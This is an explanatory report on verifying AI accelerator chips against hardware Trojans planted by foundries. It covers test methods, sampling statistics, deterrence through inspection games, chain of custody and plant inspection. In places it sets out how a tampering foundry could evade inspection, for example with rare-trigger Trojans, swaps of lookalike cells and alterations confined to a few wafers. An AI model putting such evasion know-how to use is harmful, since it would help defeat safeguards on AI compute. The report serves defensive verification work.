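Functional tests feed a chip inputs and check its outputs. They can find a missing safeguard or a clumsy bypass, however physically small, if the inputs happen to exercise it. The tester needs a specification of correct behaviour, which the designer can supply, but not a golden chip (a trusted reference copy).

Electrical tests can miss a Trojan that has a rare trigger. Suppose a Trojan disables the licence check after receiving one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible numbers, so a tester checking a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A Trojan could also require several such numbers in the right order.

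Testers do better if they know which conditions inside the chip are rare, since an attacker is likely to use those as a trigger. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) looked for such conditions in processors whose internal design the buyer cannot see. They simulated an open-source processor running ordinary programs and noted which signals rarely changed. A language model then wrote programs to produce those rare conditions, and the researchers ran them on two other processors, one with the same instruction set and one with a similar design. The programs produced more than 80 percent of the rarest 5 percent of conditions.

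That is useful progress, but the processors were small open-source designs, and no open-source design closely resembles an AI accelerator. One might closely resemble the security block if the designer used Caliptra or OpenTitan. Triggering the Trojan also helps only if the Trojan then changes something the tester measures, and a rigged random-number generator might not.

### Power and electromagnetic fingerprints

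Each time a transistor switches, it draws a little current and gives off a faint electromagnetic signal. A tester can run the same program on many chips, record both, and look for a chip whose measurements differ. In principle this can reveal added logic, and sometimes altered transistors, even if the chip's outputs are all correct.

A small Trojan produces a tiny signal. A thousand extra gates need about 4,000 transistors, or one in every 20 million on an H100. If power use were proportional to transistor count, they would draw 35 millionths of a watt out of the chip's 700 watts. Untampered chips differ from one another by far more than that, partly because the factory switches off different units on each. The tester has a better chance of detecting the Trojan by placing a probe directly over the security block while the rest of the chip is idle. In a block of 4 million transistors, the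 same Trojan would account for a tenth of a percent. But most of it may be inactive until its trigger arrives, which would weaken the signal further.

The bigger difficulty is getting a reliable reference chip. Hasan and colleagues note that most of these methods need golden chips to show what a normal signal looks like. If a foundry has altered the main masks, every chip made with them has the Trojan, including any the foundry offers as golden. Another foundry cannot easily make a substitute, since its transistors would have a different fingerprint even with the same design.

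The verifier can make its own reference by recording the fingerprints of several chips and then delayering those same chips. If the examiners find nothing wrong, the verifier can compare intact chips against the recordings. This extends the results of an expensive examination to many more chips, but it relies on the examination to catch any alterations. If all the delayered chips had altered doping that the microscope missed, intact chips with the same alteration would match the reference.

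Without a reference, the tester can still sort the chips into groups and look for outliers. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with power measurements. This method could catch a foundry that altered only one wafer, but it would miss a change made to every chip.

### Measurements taken while the foundry makes the chip

During manufacture, each layer of a chip is exposed until the next one covers it, so the foundry can photograph it without stripping anything. Foundries already inspect wafers this way to find defects. At NIST's January 2026 workshop on tracing chips, Effendi Leobandung of IBM presented a method that uses such in-line data for security. NIST describes it as a non-destructive way to detect malicious tampering during fabrication.

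*Wafer Inspection and Verification* (Leobandung, 2022), an IBM patent application, describes comparing an image of a partly made wafer with a reference image. Optical tools cover whole wafers quickly but can miss fine changes, while electron beams show finer detail but take longer. The reference could be an image calculated from the layout file, so the method does not strictly require a golden chip. An image of an earlier wafer would work only if that wafer was clean.

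In-line images could cover every wafer, which is impossible when examining finished chips at this resolution. But the foundry supplies the images, as it supplies the production data that the Pentagon checks. The method therefore protects mainly against insiders unless the verifier controls the inspection tool or watches the plant use it. NIST's summary includes no detection rates, so IBM's method remains a promising proposal.

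### Comparing the methods

The times below leave out preparation. The shares are rough judgements for a product made in hundreds of thousands.

| Method | Finest detail | Time per chip | Damage to the chip | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tomography of a pillar | 4 nm | 40 hours for a piece under 5 µm across | Destroyed | A few chips |
| X-ray laminography | 19 nm | 60 hours for a 40 µm region | Unpackaged and thinned | A few chips |
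| Laboratory X-rays (NIST) | 75–80 nm | 2 to 10 hours for 1,200 µm³ | Thinned to a few layers | A few chips |
| Infrared light | About 500 nm | Under an hour | None, if the cooler comes off safely | Thousands |
| Functional tests | Behaviour only | Seconds to hours | None | All |
| Power or electromagnetic signals | No image; perhaps 0.1% of a small block | Minutes | None | All, given a reference |
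| In-line images | Depends on the foundry's tool | Added to production time | None | All wafers, at least in part |

A quick test on every chip also changes how many chips a verifier must open, but only for tampering that the test can detect. In case (a), the Commerce Department could use functional tests and fingerprints on accelerators already in Malaysia, and delayer a few to supply the reference. X-ray imaging would be worth the wait when delayering handles a circuit badly, as with lookalike cells in a security block already in use. In case (c), Japan and Brazil could do the X-ray imaging domestically, since both run synchrotrons, but they would still need Huawei's layout to know what the image should show.

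## Choosing how many chips to inspect

A verifier can delayer or X-ray only a small share of a foundry's output. The share it needs to inspect depends mainly on how many chips the adversary altered, but also on how often examiners recognise an altered chip and what the adversary stands to lose if they do.

### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose a foundry ships *N* chips, *D* of them altered, and the verifier picks *n* at random. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The verifier can choose its sample in C(*N*, *n*) ways, and C(*N* − *D*, *n*) of those samples contain only clean chips. If examiners recognise every altered chip they open, the chance of catching at least one is

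*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

If two of ten chips are altered, a verifier who opens three at random could draw any of 120 samples. Of these, 56 contain no altered chip, so the chance of catching at least one is 64 in 120, or 53 percent.

When the sample is a tiny part of the output, taking one chip out hardly changes the mix. Each pick then has about the same chance, *D*/*N*, of being an altered chip, and the formula becomes

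*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *D*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Examiners also miss things. If the sensitivity is *s*, each pick exposes the tampering with a probability of only *sD*/*N*, so

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *sD*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether states divert nuclear material, uses the same arithmetic. It combines the chance of selecting a falsified item with the chance of identifying it as false. To choose *D*, it divides the amount of material that would matter by the amount in each item, which gives the fewest items a state would have to falsify.

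A verifier can choose how many chips to inspect by first deciding how much cheating it needs to detect. If the worry is a secret cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a cautious verifier would want to detect the cheating much earlier, perhaps at 10,000 altered chips. That is 1 percent of the output of a foundry that makes a million accelerators a year. Inspecting 299 chips at random would then give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip, provided examiners recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognise only half, the verifier needs to inspect 598.

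The total output hardly matters. If 1 percent of ten million chips were altered, 299 inspections would still be enough. The altered share matters a great deal:

| Altered chips in a million | Inspections for a 95% chance, *s* = 1 | Inspections for a 95% chance, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 1,000 | about 2,990 | about 5,980 |
| 100 | about 29,500 | about 59,000 |
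| 10 | about 259,000 | about 518,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | Impossible |

The lower rows account for the sample being a noticeable share of the output, which the short formula ignores. In the last row, a verifier with a sensitivity of one half could destroy all million chips and still have only a 50 percent chance of finding the altered one.

When the same share of chips has been altered, a verifier must destroy a larger share of a small batch than of a large one to detect the tampering. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on circuits that detect Trojans while a chip runs, estimates that a 99 percent chance of detection would require destroying 8 percent of a batch of 100,000 chips with 50 altered (8,000 chips), but 58 percent of a batch of 10,000 with five altered (5,800 chips). The exact formula gives slightly higher figures, 8.8 and 60 percent.

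The IAEA often accepts a chance of detection much lower than 95 percent. Its usual levels are 20, 50 and 90 percent, which would take 23, 69 and 230 perfect inspections in the example with 10,000 altered chips. If the cheating continues, even a 20 percent chance each year becomes 67 percent over five years, but by then the altered chips from the first year would have been running for years.

The agency's shortcut for calculating the sample size gives 300 in this example, while the exact calculation gives 299. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the shortcut never exceeds the exact sample size by more than three items in the cases that matter for safeguards. At $30,000 per accelerator, the exact calculation could therefore save up to $90,000.

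### Altering a few wafers instead of the whole run

A single perfect inspection would reveal a change to the main masks, so a foundry that expects inspections has a reason to alter only a few chips. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that the foundry may use separate masks for part of a batch whenever the gain exceeds their cost.

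The cost of new masks is not much of an obstacle to a foundry that wants to alter chips. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of AI chip, puts a full mask set for a 28-nanometre process at $2–3 million. A set for a leading process probably costs well over $10 million, but the foundry needs to replace only the masks for the layers it changes. If a set of 60 masks cost $15 million, each would cost $250,000 on average, and four would cost $1 million. The foundry could use those four to make 10,000 altered accelerators worth $300 million. The wafers would add almost nothing to the cost, because the foundry would have processed them for its customer anyway.

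The risk of exposure is a bigger problem for the adversary than the expense. Somebody has to order the extra masks, get them past inspection and swap them in while about 170 wafers are processed, and each step leaves records and involves people who might talk.

A mask normally prints a whole wafer, so a verifier can check one chip per wafer instead of picking chips at random. A million large chips fill nearly 17,000 wafers. If the foundry altered just one wafer, or about 60 chips, random picking would take nearly 49,000 inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered chip. Opening one chip from every wafer would take about 17,000 inspections and find the change for certain, if the examination were perfect. But the verifier would have to know which wafer each chip came from, and the foundry keeps those records.

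*TPAD* concludes that a verifier needs a nondestructive test to find alterations this rare. Ashok and colleagues tried one by placing a thin diamond on a chip and using light and microwaves to map the magnetic field from the currents inside. Software then sorted the maps into groups without labels showing which chips were clean. The smallest Trojans they detected had a trigger circuit equal to 0.5 percent of the chip's logic. In a security block of 4 million transistors, that would be 20,000 transistors, and a useful trigger could be far smaller. They also used reprogrammable chips as stand-ins for altered silicon and removed the packaging first, so the method is not ready to screen accelerators.

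### Misses that repeat

The formula with *s* in it assumes that examiners miss each altered chip independently of the others. Misses caused by dust are roughly independent, because dust may hide a changed cell on one chip and leave the same cell visible on the next, so opening more chips helps.

Other misses recur on every chip, so inspecting more chips the same way won't catch them. If a foundry swaps two of the lookalike cells from *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, for example, examiners who rely on SEM images will miss the swap every time. The IAEA draws the same distinction in its measurements, where repetition reduces random error but not systematic error.

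Two laboratories could therefore both report a sensitivity of 50 percent but deserve very different levels of trust. Suppose one misses half of all altered chips at random, while the other always detects half of the possible kinds of change and never detects the rest. If 1 percent of chips are altered and 598 are inspected, the first has a 95 percent chance of catching the adversary. The second has a 50 percent chance if the adversary picks a kind of change at random, and inspecting 10,000 chips would not improve it.

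It is possible to write both effects into one formula. If *q* is the probability that the method can see this kind of change at all, and *r* is its sensitivity when it can, then

*P* ≈ *q* [1 − (1 − *rD*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

No sample can raise *P* above *q*. A foundry that knows how the verifier inspects chips will also choose a change the method cannot detect, so *q* will be close to zero.

Once the sample includes a few hundred chips, a verifier usually gains more from adding a second method than from inspecting more chips. If the second method detects half of the changes that the first cannot, the ceiling in the example rises from 50 to 75 percent. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* suggests that electrical tests or power measurements might catch some lookalike cells, but that this would probably be very difficult. Keeping such cells out of the design is cheaper and more reliable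 than trying to detect them.

The verifier should also state its confidence separately for each kind of change. In a blind test for added logic, Puschner and colleagues found all 16 added cells. At 95 percent confidence, that result is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 83 percent. A verifier who planned for that figure would open 360 chips instead of 299. Nobody has measured sensitivity to subtle doping changes on whole chips, so a verifier who relies on ordinary SEM images should report no confidence in detecting them.

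### The flexHEG sampling rate

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the most specific public proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They suggest that international inspectors extensively test a random sample of the finished devices, for example one in 1,000. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are the proposal behind the guarantee processor.

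A footnote calculates how well this would work against an attacker who slips 1,000 altered devices into the output. Each device escapes the sample with probability 0.999, so all of them escape with probability 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37 percent. Inspectors therefore have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one. The footnote correctly gives 63 percent as the chance of catching the batch, but mislabels its formula as the probability that none is sampled.

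The 63 percent also assumes that inspectors recognise any altered device they sample. Aarne and Petrie say that the more expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, could cover only part of the sample. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably pass all the cheaper tests, so against that kind of tampering only the imaged devices count. If inspectors imaged a tenth of the sample, the rate would be one in 10,000:

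| Altered devices | Chance of catching one if inspectors image the whole sample | If they image a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Besides sampling, the plan calls for distributing devices to customers at random, which makes the sampling more effective. If the attacker's company buys a tenth of the output and wants to receive 1,000 altered devices, the attacker has to alter about 10,000. The same imaged sample then has a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered device, instead of 9.5 percent.

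Aarne and Petrie conclude that defeating all the layers of protection together looks extremely difficult, "even for a small number of chips". Inspecting a sample of chips gives almost no support to the claim about small numbers. If only ten chips were altered, protection would have to come from oversight of the plant.

### From detection to deterrence

An adversary who thinks about the odds may give up long before the verifier reaches 95 percent. Let *G* be the gain from undetected cheating, *L* the loss if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. On average, cheating brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when

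*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the verifier needs a detection chance above 50 percent. If the loss is nine times the gain, just over 10 percent is enough.

This calculation belongs to the theory of inspection games, which grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s and has since spread to accounting, insurance and environmental law (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir 2002, *Inspection games*). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state under a disarmament treaty.

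Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket inspections in Munich. If a fare costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, checking one passenger in 20 makes dodging the fare cost as much on average as paying it. The city's treasurer nevertheless complained that inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Part of Avenhaus's explanation is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time. A foundry that could predict which chips a verifier would inspect would escape detection in a similar way.

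The chance of detection needed to deter tampering differs enormously between adversaries. In case (a), suppose a smuggler offers TSMC $50 million and discovery would cost the company $20 billion in orders. The chance needed is then 0.25 percent, and if 1 percent of the chips are altered, one good inspection a year would provide more than that. An insider who takes a bribe does not bear the company's loss, so the threat of prison has to deter them instead.

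For the governments in case (b), nobody can put a dollar value on the gain. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model in which two powers have agreed to restrain their AI development. The agreement has a value of 1, *U* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. The agreement is stable if *U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1. With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, *w* has to be below 74 percent for the agreement to be stable.

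Aarne and Petrie's model does not include a detection probability, but one is easy to add. Suppose a cheater wins 95 percent of the time if nobody notices, and half the time if the other side finds out and starts racing too. Keeping *w* below 74 percent then requires a detection chance of about 47 percent, or 63 perfect inspections in the main example. If a government values winning at 2 instead of 1.5, the required chance rises to 88 percent, or 209 inspections. They warn that their results are very sensitive to *U*, but a verifier can guard against being wrong about it by opening fewer than 150 extra chips. This holds only for changes that the examiners can see.

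The adversary can also choose how many chips to alter, and may alter only a few. Suppose that each altered chip is worth *g* to it, that it keeps none of this gain if caught, and that each inspection's chance of missing an alteration is independent of the others. Cheating then loses money on average, however many chips it alters, if *n* is at least *gN*/(*sL*). If inspections are perfect, the verifier needs at least as many as the gain from altering every chip divided by the loss from being caught. For example, altering a million accelerators worth $30,000 each to the adversary would gain it $30 billion. If being caught would cost it $300 million, the verifier would need 100 perfect inspections. This rule does not fit espionage, for which one altered chip may be enough.

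In cryptography, a covert adversary is an opponent who will cheat only if the risk of discovery is low enough. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* rates a protocol by its deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the paper's basic protocol, one party sends two encrypted copies of a circuit. The other opens one at random to check it and uses the unopened one, which gives a deterrence factor of one half. With ten copies, all but one of which are opened, it is nine tenths.

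The verifier of an AI chip does much the same thing, opening some chips so that it can trust the rest. It also accepts the same limitation, since Aumann and Lindell state that their definition does not rule out successful cheating. Sampling will not deter a government that can tolerate being caught, or that expects to win before anyone can respond, because such a government is not a covert adversary.

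### When a defect and sabotage look alike

Everything in the last few paragraphs depends on detection leading to punishment. Aarne and Petrie explicitly make this assumption, focusing on detection and supposing that some form of retaliation can deter any attack that inspectors could detect. But when an examiner finds a cell that does not match the layout, the mismatch alone does not show what caused it. The foundry may blame a manufacturing fault, a late correction that nobody recorded, or the wrong version of the file.

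Some of these excuses are easy to test. Random faults damage circuits and almost never turn one working cell into another. If the examiners find a suspicious cell, they can open more chips from the same wafer and look at the same spot, much as the IAEA draws up a new sampling plan after finding a defect. If a random fault occurs at that spot in one chip in a million, finding it on a second chip almost rules out chance. A flaw in the mask would also repeat across chips, but it would normally look like a blob or a gap, not a properly drawn cell.

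In other cases, inspectors may never learn whether a flaw was deliberate or who was responsible. Slightly wrong doping in a random-number generator could result from sabotage or a badly controlled process, and the foundry can reasonably say that doping always varies. Even an obvious Trojan does not show who ordered it, and a government that blames a rogue engineer may be telling the truth.

This doubt weakens deterrence, and the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the verifier always rejects the altered chips, so the cheater gains nothing once detected, but that punishment follows only with probability *a*. The threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *aL*). With equal gain and loss:

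| Chance that detection leads to punishment | Detection chance needed | Inspections, with 1% altered and *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 69 |
| 50% | 67% | 110 |
| 10% | 91% | 239 |

A larger sample can therefore make up for a lot of doubt, as long as the verifier rejects the chips. If the two sides argue for years while the altered chips stay in use, the cheater keeps the gain unless punished. The condition then becomes *pa* > *G*/(*G* + *L*), and when gain and loss are equal, no sample is large enough if *a* is one half or less.

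The verifier should therefore decide the consequences before anyone opens a chip. The simplest rule is that an unexplained difference in the security block disqualifies every chip from the affected wafers, whatever the cause. In case (a), the Commerce Department could apply this rule to Nvidia's exports without accusing anyone. In case (b), the two governments would have to write the rule into the agreement and reserve harsher measures for changes that recur and clearly weaken the feature.

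False alarms make it harder to choose a sample size. The IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at about 1 percent. If one clean chip in 1,000 showed an unexplained difference, a sample of 299 clean chips would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one. That chance would fall to 1 percent only if no more than about one clean chip in 30,000 showed such a difference.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest party may suffer anyway. In Avenhaus's model, if the false alarm probability is *α* and each false alarm causes an honest party a loss of *F*, the required detection chance rises to (*G* + *αF*)/(*G* + *L*). Avenhaus also finds that if the other side can't tell whether the inspector will verify at all, false alarms leave no equilibrium in which that side always complies. If the inspector instead announces its procedure first and is sure to follow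 it, compliance becomes an equilibrium. A chip verifier therefore has reason to publish its sample size and its rules for raising an alarm, while keeping secret which chips it will choose.

An inspector who finds a Trojan may also need to prove it to others. In Aumann and Lindell's model, an honest party who detects cheating cannot convince a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a paper that extends the model, adds a certificate that anyone can check and a dishonest accuser cannot forge. Chips have no exact equivalent, because delayering destroys the main evidence and a government could fake the images. The nearest substitute is other chips from the same wafer. If the US government announced that it had found a Trojan in a Huawei chip, it could give sealed chips from that wafer to laboratories in other countries, which could inspect the same spot.

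### What a sampling programme would cost

No public source prices such a programme, but a rough estimate is possible for a security block of one square millimetre on each of 299 or 598 accelerators. A 91-beam microscope with 1-nanometre pixels needs about 37 hours to image 100 layers of the block. The 299 blocks would take about 11,000 hours, which two microscopes could manage in a year. The prices of microscopes, staff and laboratory space below are assumptions:

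| Yearly cost | 299 chips | 598 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at $30,000 | $9 million | $18 million |
| Two or four microscopes at $10 million, spread over five years | $4 million | $8 million |
| 25 or 50 staff at $250,000 | $6 million | $12.5 million |
| Clean room, preparation equipment and supplies | $5 million | $8 million |
| Total | $24 million | $46 million |

A million accelerators at $30,000 each are worth $30 billion, so the programme would cost between 0.08 and 0.15 percent of their value. Even at five times the estimate, the cost would stay under 1 percent. But the sample covers one product from one foundry, so a regulator who wanted the same confidence about each of four products would need four samples.

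The verifier could avoid most of the cost in the first row by taking the compute silicon before packaging. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips made of several pieces of silicon, puts a 5-nanometre process at $0.25 per square millimetre. At that rate, the silicon of an H100 costs about $200, and 299 pieces cost about $61,000. Chips that fail the factory's ordinary tests come from the same masks and would be cheaper still, because nobody can sell them. The verifier would still want some finished accelerators in the sample, since somebody could tamper with a chip during packaging.

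The cost rises quickly as the verifier tries to rule out smaller numbers of altered chips. At about $81,000 per inspection, a 95 percent chance of catching 1,000 altered chips in a million would cost roughly $240 million a year, which a large government could justify for a treaty. Opening a chip from every wafer, to be sure of catching a single altered one, would cost about $1.35 billion. Well before spending reached that level, the verifier would do better to pay people to watch the masks and wafers inside the plant.

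## Supervising production and tying inspected chips to installed ones

The sampling figures assume that the verifier picks at random from every chip a foundry makes, and that customers install the chips the verifier didn't pick. A foundry that wanted to cheat would probably try to violate those assumptions before it tried to get a tampered chip past inspection with an electron microscope.

Suppose SMIC makes a million accelerators and alters 10,000 of them. It could hand inspectors 299 chips from clean wafers, or let them choose and then swap any altered chips for clean ones on the way to the laboratory. It could also leave the 10,000 off the list that inspectors choose from and deliver them anyway. In each case, the laboratory could test every chip it receives correctly and still find no alterations.

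### Following chips from the wafer to the server

The list of chips must be final before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will take. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya describes an identifying number that testers burn into a chip's fuses while the chip is still on the wafer. The number typically gives the chip's production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so a smuggler could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses but could not change it to a number of their choice without opening the chip and rewiring it.

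TSMC would not want to publish how many chips it makes for each customer. nacicankaya suggests that it instead publish a single digital fingerprint of its chip list, computed with a Merkle tree. A computer fingerprints each entry, then each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. If anyone later changes an entry, the list no longer matches the published fingerprint. To prove that one chip is on a list of a million, TSMC would have to reveal only that entry and about 20 fingerprints.

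The fingerprint does not show that the original list was complete. nacicankaya thinks it is contrived to worry that TSMC left chips off the list before governments had any reason to hide them. That is fair for chips it has already made, but under a treaty a government would have such a reason, so inspectors would need to count the wafers and account for every position on them, including the rejects. On a run of a million large chips, a foundry that overstated its rejects by one percentage point would gain about 10,000 unlisted chips.

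Devices that fail testing can still reach customers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, a test equipment maker, describes tracing some returned devices at a previous company to parts that someone had sold after they failed a test. Aarne and Petrie want a trusted facility to destroy failed devices.

Next, the two sides draw the sample in a way that neither controls. Washington and Beijing could each pick a secret random number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Once both fingerprints are public, the two sides reveal their numbers, and a program that both have checked uses the sum to pick chips from the list. The draw is random as long as at least one of the numbers is. The side that reveals second could calculate the result beforehand and claim a computer failure if it disliked the sample, so the agreement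 should treat a refusal to reveal as a failed inspection.

Inspectors need custody of the whole batch before they draw the sample, because a foundry that knows the selection and still holds the chips can swap them. They put the selected chips in tamper-evident packaging with both sides' seals and log every handover until the laboratory opens it. They should also seal a neighbouring chip from the same wafer for use in a dispute, much as drug testers keep a second sample from each athlete.

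Several laboratories should share the inspection work, with chips assigned to them at random. If three laboratories split 299 chips equally and one reports every chip as clean regardless of what it finds, the other two still examine 199. The chance of catching an alteration present in 1 percent of chips then falls from 95 to 86 percent. Increasing the sample to about 450 chips would restore the 95 percent chance.

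The remaining chips go to customers at random, so that a front company cannot arrange to receive the altered ones. Random assignment works in case (a), where Nvidia has customers in many countries. It does little for Huawei's chips in cases (b) and (c), because if nearly all the buyers are Chinese, altered chips will reach an owner under Beijing's authority however they are assigned.

Finally, inspectors check identities again when the owner installs the chips. The number in the fuses is weak proof because the foundry controls what is written there. It could give an altered wafer the same numbers as a clean one, let inspectors register and sample the clean wafer, and ship the altered one. The list should also include a public key for each chip, so that an inspector can check the installed chip's signature. An altered chip with a duplicate number would fail this check unless somebody had copied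 the private key.

That requirement conflicts with the advice to create keys only after delivery. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) mentions a public record of each fabrication stage that identifies a chip by its PUF or by a key from its own random-number generator. A verifier could use such a key to identify the chip in transit, then replace the key at installation.

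Some chips will go missing on the way to installation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder responsible for them, which would give every company in the supply chain a reason to check its deliveries.

Inspectors could avoid much of this by sampling chips from the racks. They would arrive at a data centre unannounced, have a randomly chosen accelerator sign a number while it was running, and remove it on the spot. They would then know that the chip they opened had been installed. The disadvantages are that each sample uses up a finished accelerator instead of a piece of bare silicon, that altered chips may run for months before anyone finds them, and that the owner has to let inspectors in.

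In case (c) it is probably the only good option. Japan and Brazil will not get access to SMIC's plant, and the Huawei chips they can buy may not match the ones in Chinese data centres.

### Watching the plant

Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring a rival's factory. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, each side kept inspectors at a former missile plant in the other's country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the plant but could not go inside it. Checking vehicles worked because missiles are big, but the wafers for 10,000 accelerators weigh about 22 kilograms and fit in seven standard carrying boxes.

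Aarne and Petrie would therefore put inspectors inside. They wrote their plan mainly for guarantee processors, but a verifier could try most of it on any chip:

- Each major bloc keeps a representative on site at all times, and cameras cover every facility involved.
- Machines make only the agreed design unless an international body authorises another.
- Somebody other than the manufacturer tests every chip, and chance decides which test site it goes to.
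- The plant controls access and checks its employees' backgrounds, for example for links to intelligence services.
- Outside teams, including intelligence agencies, try to defeat the whole process and earn a reward if they succeed.

Aarne and Petrie argue that even an imperfect version of this would probably keep production from being the weakest link. In their scenario, an attacker would have to secretly compromise several machines while inspectors were present, add a backdoor to particular batches, rig the draw so that those batches went to a corrupt test site, and then avoid detection in the final sample.

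A careful attacker could skip some of those steps. A Trojan with a rare trigger will usually pass testing at an honest site, so the attacker doesn't need to rig the draw. If the attacker changes the main masks, every chip has the Trojan, so the attacker doesn't need to control which customer gets which chip. The attacker still has to get the altered masks into use and avoid detection when the sampled chips are imaged, but imaging may miss a change that only swaps cells that look alike.

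The person on site would probably not notice either. Wafers travel between machines in closed boxes, and an altered mask looks like any other to the naked eye. Inspectors would do better to follow the masks, which are not on Aarne and Petrie's list. A product needs perhaps 60 of them, plus duplicates. Inspectors could image every mask before use with the kind of machine foundries already own, compare it with the agreed layout and the foundry's legitimate corrections, and keep it under seal when it is not in a machine.

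Mask checks also cover changes that are hard to detect by delayering. Two cells with identical vias still differ in the masks for other layers. A foundry normally also needs a different mask to alter the doping of a few chosen transistors. But changing a machine's settings could weaken every transistor on a wafer without a new mask, so the locks would have to cover settings as well as designs.

The claim about the weakest link is plausible if mask checks are added. An owner trying to defeat the feature would probably find it easier to buy a stolen key, exploit a firmware bug or attack the chip at leisure in its own building. Without mask checks, the plant could remain the easiest place to make a change that no laboratory will detect. Nobody appears to have run the trial attacks that Aarne and Petrie recommend, so the claim is still untested.

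### Inspectors in a shared plant

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting the plants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking, together with halting production at any plant that inspectors cannot track, would be technically sufficient today. But they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which are the main ones for a foundry.

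Scher and Thiergart (2024) are similarly hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Assuming substantial political will, they rate it highly feasible to start inspecting plants within a year, using resident inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits.

Locking the machines would be awkward in a plant with many customers. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and a lithography machine can print a batch of 25 wafers in about six minutes before moving on to another design. If a person had to approve each change of design, each machine might need more than 200 approvals a day. Software could approve designs from a signed list instead, but the list would have to include every customer's products, and a dishonest foundry could enter an altered Nvidia mask under another customer's name. TSMC could reserve some machines for accelerators,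 but it would then have less flexibility in how it used its most expensive equipment.

The industry already resists much milder demands. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told NIST that its members treat even their suppliers' names as confidential, because customers and competitors are often the same companies. The association lobbies against regulation, so it may exaggerate, but a camera in the plant would reveal far more than a list of suppliers. Flashbots' *Trustless Supply Chains* also warns that TSMC or Samsung might deny their best manufacturing processes to a design team that published proof linking images of a chip to its layout.

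TSMC might accept a narrower version in case (a). A few American or Taiwanese observers could check the masks for Nvidia's security block, count the wafers and take custody of samples, without monitoring other customers' products. Coleman's panel outlined a similar arrangement for classified chips. The Commerce Department could make this supervision a condition of export licences for Nvidia's chips, which would give TSMC a strong reason to agree.

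In case (b), China would want its own observers in Tainan. After the recent leak cases at TSMC, Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit Chinese officials. Inspectors from a third country are more realistic, if Beijing would trust them. Samsung makes chips for itself and for other companies, so inspectors in its plants might learn about both. Its new plant in Texas may be easier to organise around inspections than its older ones in South Korea.

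SMIC has fewer foreign customers to protect, and Beijing can order it to cooperate. But American inspectors in Shanghai would learn which machines it uses, who supplies them and how many of its chips are defective, information Washington needs to tighten its export controls. China would probably want limits on those controls before letting inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a small group of experts from each country check the designs under strict information security, though this would protect trade secrets less well from the experts' own governments than from competitors.

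### Checking the examiners

A foundry has reason to distrust the verifier too. A Chinese laboratory could falsely claim to have found a Trojan in an Nvidia chip to disqualify a whole shipment, and an American one could do the same to Huawei. The chip would be destroyed before anyone could object. The laboratory would still have its images, but Flashbots points out that nothing ties them to a particular chip.

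Workshop participants worked on this problem and published their notes on Flashbots' forum as *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*. They asked whether an examiner could stop halfway through destroying a chip and keep the rest as evidence. But a chip proves its identity with secrets it can use only while it works, so a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to do so. They suggested a watermark in the hardware but did not work out how to make one.

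The fuses that record the chip's number might serve instead. Blown fuses are fairly large, so an examiner could photograph the number in the same set of images as the chip's security block. A determined forger could still combine images of two chips, so the sealed neighbour from the same wafer is better evidence.

A laboratory might skip the work and report every chip clean. The workshop's answer is to plant altered chips among the samples, after committing to a secret list of which ones they are. If a laboratory examines only half its chips, five planted ones give a 97 percent chance that it skips at least one and has to guess whether that chip is clean.

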